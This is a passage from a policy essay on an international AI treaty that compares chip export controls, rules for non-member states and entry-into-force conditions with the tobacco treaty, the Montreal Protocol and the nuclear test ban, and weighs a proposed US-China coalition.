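It isn't possible to calculate a leakage rate for the original export controls. Nobody has published how much computing Chinese companies rented abroad because of them, and Alibaba, which sells cloud services worldwide, would have wanted foreign data centres anyway.

The case is good evidence that AI development can relocate with very little effort, and that a country that controls the chips can pursue it across borders. No tobacco-growing country has comparable power over cigarette makers. But this rule is meant to keep a rival behind, not to make AI safe. It doesn't require any model to pass a test, and American companies may use the same chips to take the same risks. Trying to keep a rival behind also makes a treaty with that rival harder to reach. The World Internet Conference paper objects to export controls partly for this reason, and argues that they haven't stopped AI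 from spreading.

### What could be done about non-members

The tobacco treaty allows its Parties to trade freely with countries that stay out, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required its members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and, later, to stop selling to them. A country that stayed out to protect its industry therefore risked losing customers and supplies.

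An AI treaty could do the same with chips. Members would sell them only to countries that accepted the rules, and would refuse to rent computing power to developers from anywhere else. Drafters could easily forget the rental rule. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, but only the one by Scher and colleagues also restricts non-members' access to cloud computing. The other two would leave developers in non-member countries free to rent computing power, as Chinese companies did.

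Members would also have to deal with countries that break no rules themselves but let others evade them. One model is the American rule, under which the Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia would find it hard to ignore such a threat from the United States. A treaty could make the penalties fairer by letting an independent body decide which countries had tolerated evasion and giving those accused a right to reply. The penalties would also have to comply with trade law, since the panel in the Thai cigarette case allowed a restriction only where no milder measure would do.

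Threatening to cut off chips works best against countries that can't make their own, and less well against those already cut off. The United States has already carried out much of this threat against China, but it could still offer to lift the restrictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, Washington could replace bans on whole countries with rules about particular uses. Chinese companies would then get chips if they accepted inspection, and American companies would gain sales. Officials who value the ban because it slows China down would have little interest in this deal.

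A treaty can also set conditions on when it takes effect. The tobacco treaty needed any 40 ratifications, so it could take effect without any large cigarette producer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires 44 named states to ratify. This reassures each state that it won't be bound while its rivals are free, but it also gives each of them a veto, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. In the example of ten AI projects, the risk falls from 40% to 10% if nine countries go ahead, even with relocation, but stays at 40% if they wait for the tenth.

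The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The obvious equivalent for AI would be a share of the world's advanced chips, but that could let the treaty start without China, the country most likely to catch up with the United States. Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips to China, or about 6%. It would be better to require ratification by both the United States and China, and by other countries that hold a set share of the remaining chips. The United States and China would each have a veto, but a treaty missing either of them would do little about catastrophic risk anyway.

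The last option is for a few leading states to agree first and bring in others later. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition and govern it through a joint council. The coalition would use benefits, sanctions and ultimately active disruption to deal with countries that keep developing dangerous AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

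That estimate may be too short, judging by Z.AI's delays. Companies that are behind learn a lot from the leaders' models, and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped. But they would still have published research and the models that anyone can already download. Two years is also not long to persuade or coerce every other capable country, though negotiating with a few countries is much easier than negotiating with the whole world.

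This proposal is very demanding. Its limit of 10²⁴ operations is below what Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. They accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. The same two governments could begin with something milder, such as testing before release and warning each other of serious incidents, and still cover most frontier developers. A milder agreement would also let each side practice checking the other before either had much to lose from being deceived.

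Starting small also creates a political problem. African and South-East Asian governments pushed for some of the strongest terms in the tobacco treaty, and they would have no vote in a council of two. The World Internet Conference paper proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of any framework, partly to give developing countries a say. Malaysia and Indonesia, where developers would look next for computing power, may resent rules they had no part in writing. The coalition would need them early, along with South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to the chip industry. It would also need Taiwan, which makes the chips but can't join a UN treaty, so Washington and Beijing would have to agree on another way to include it.
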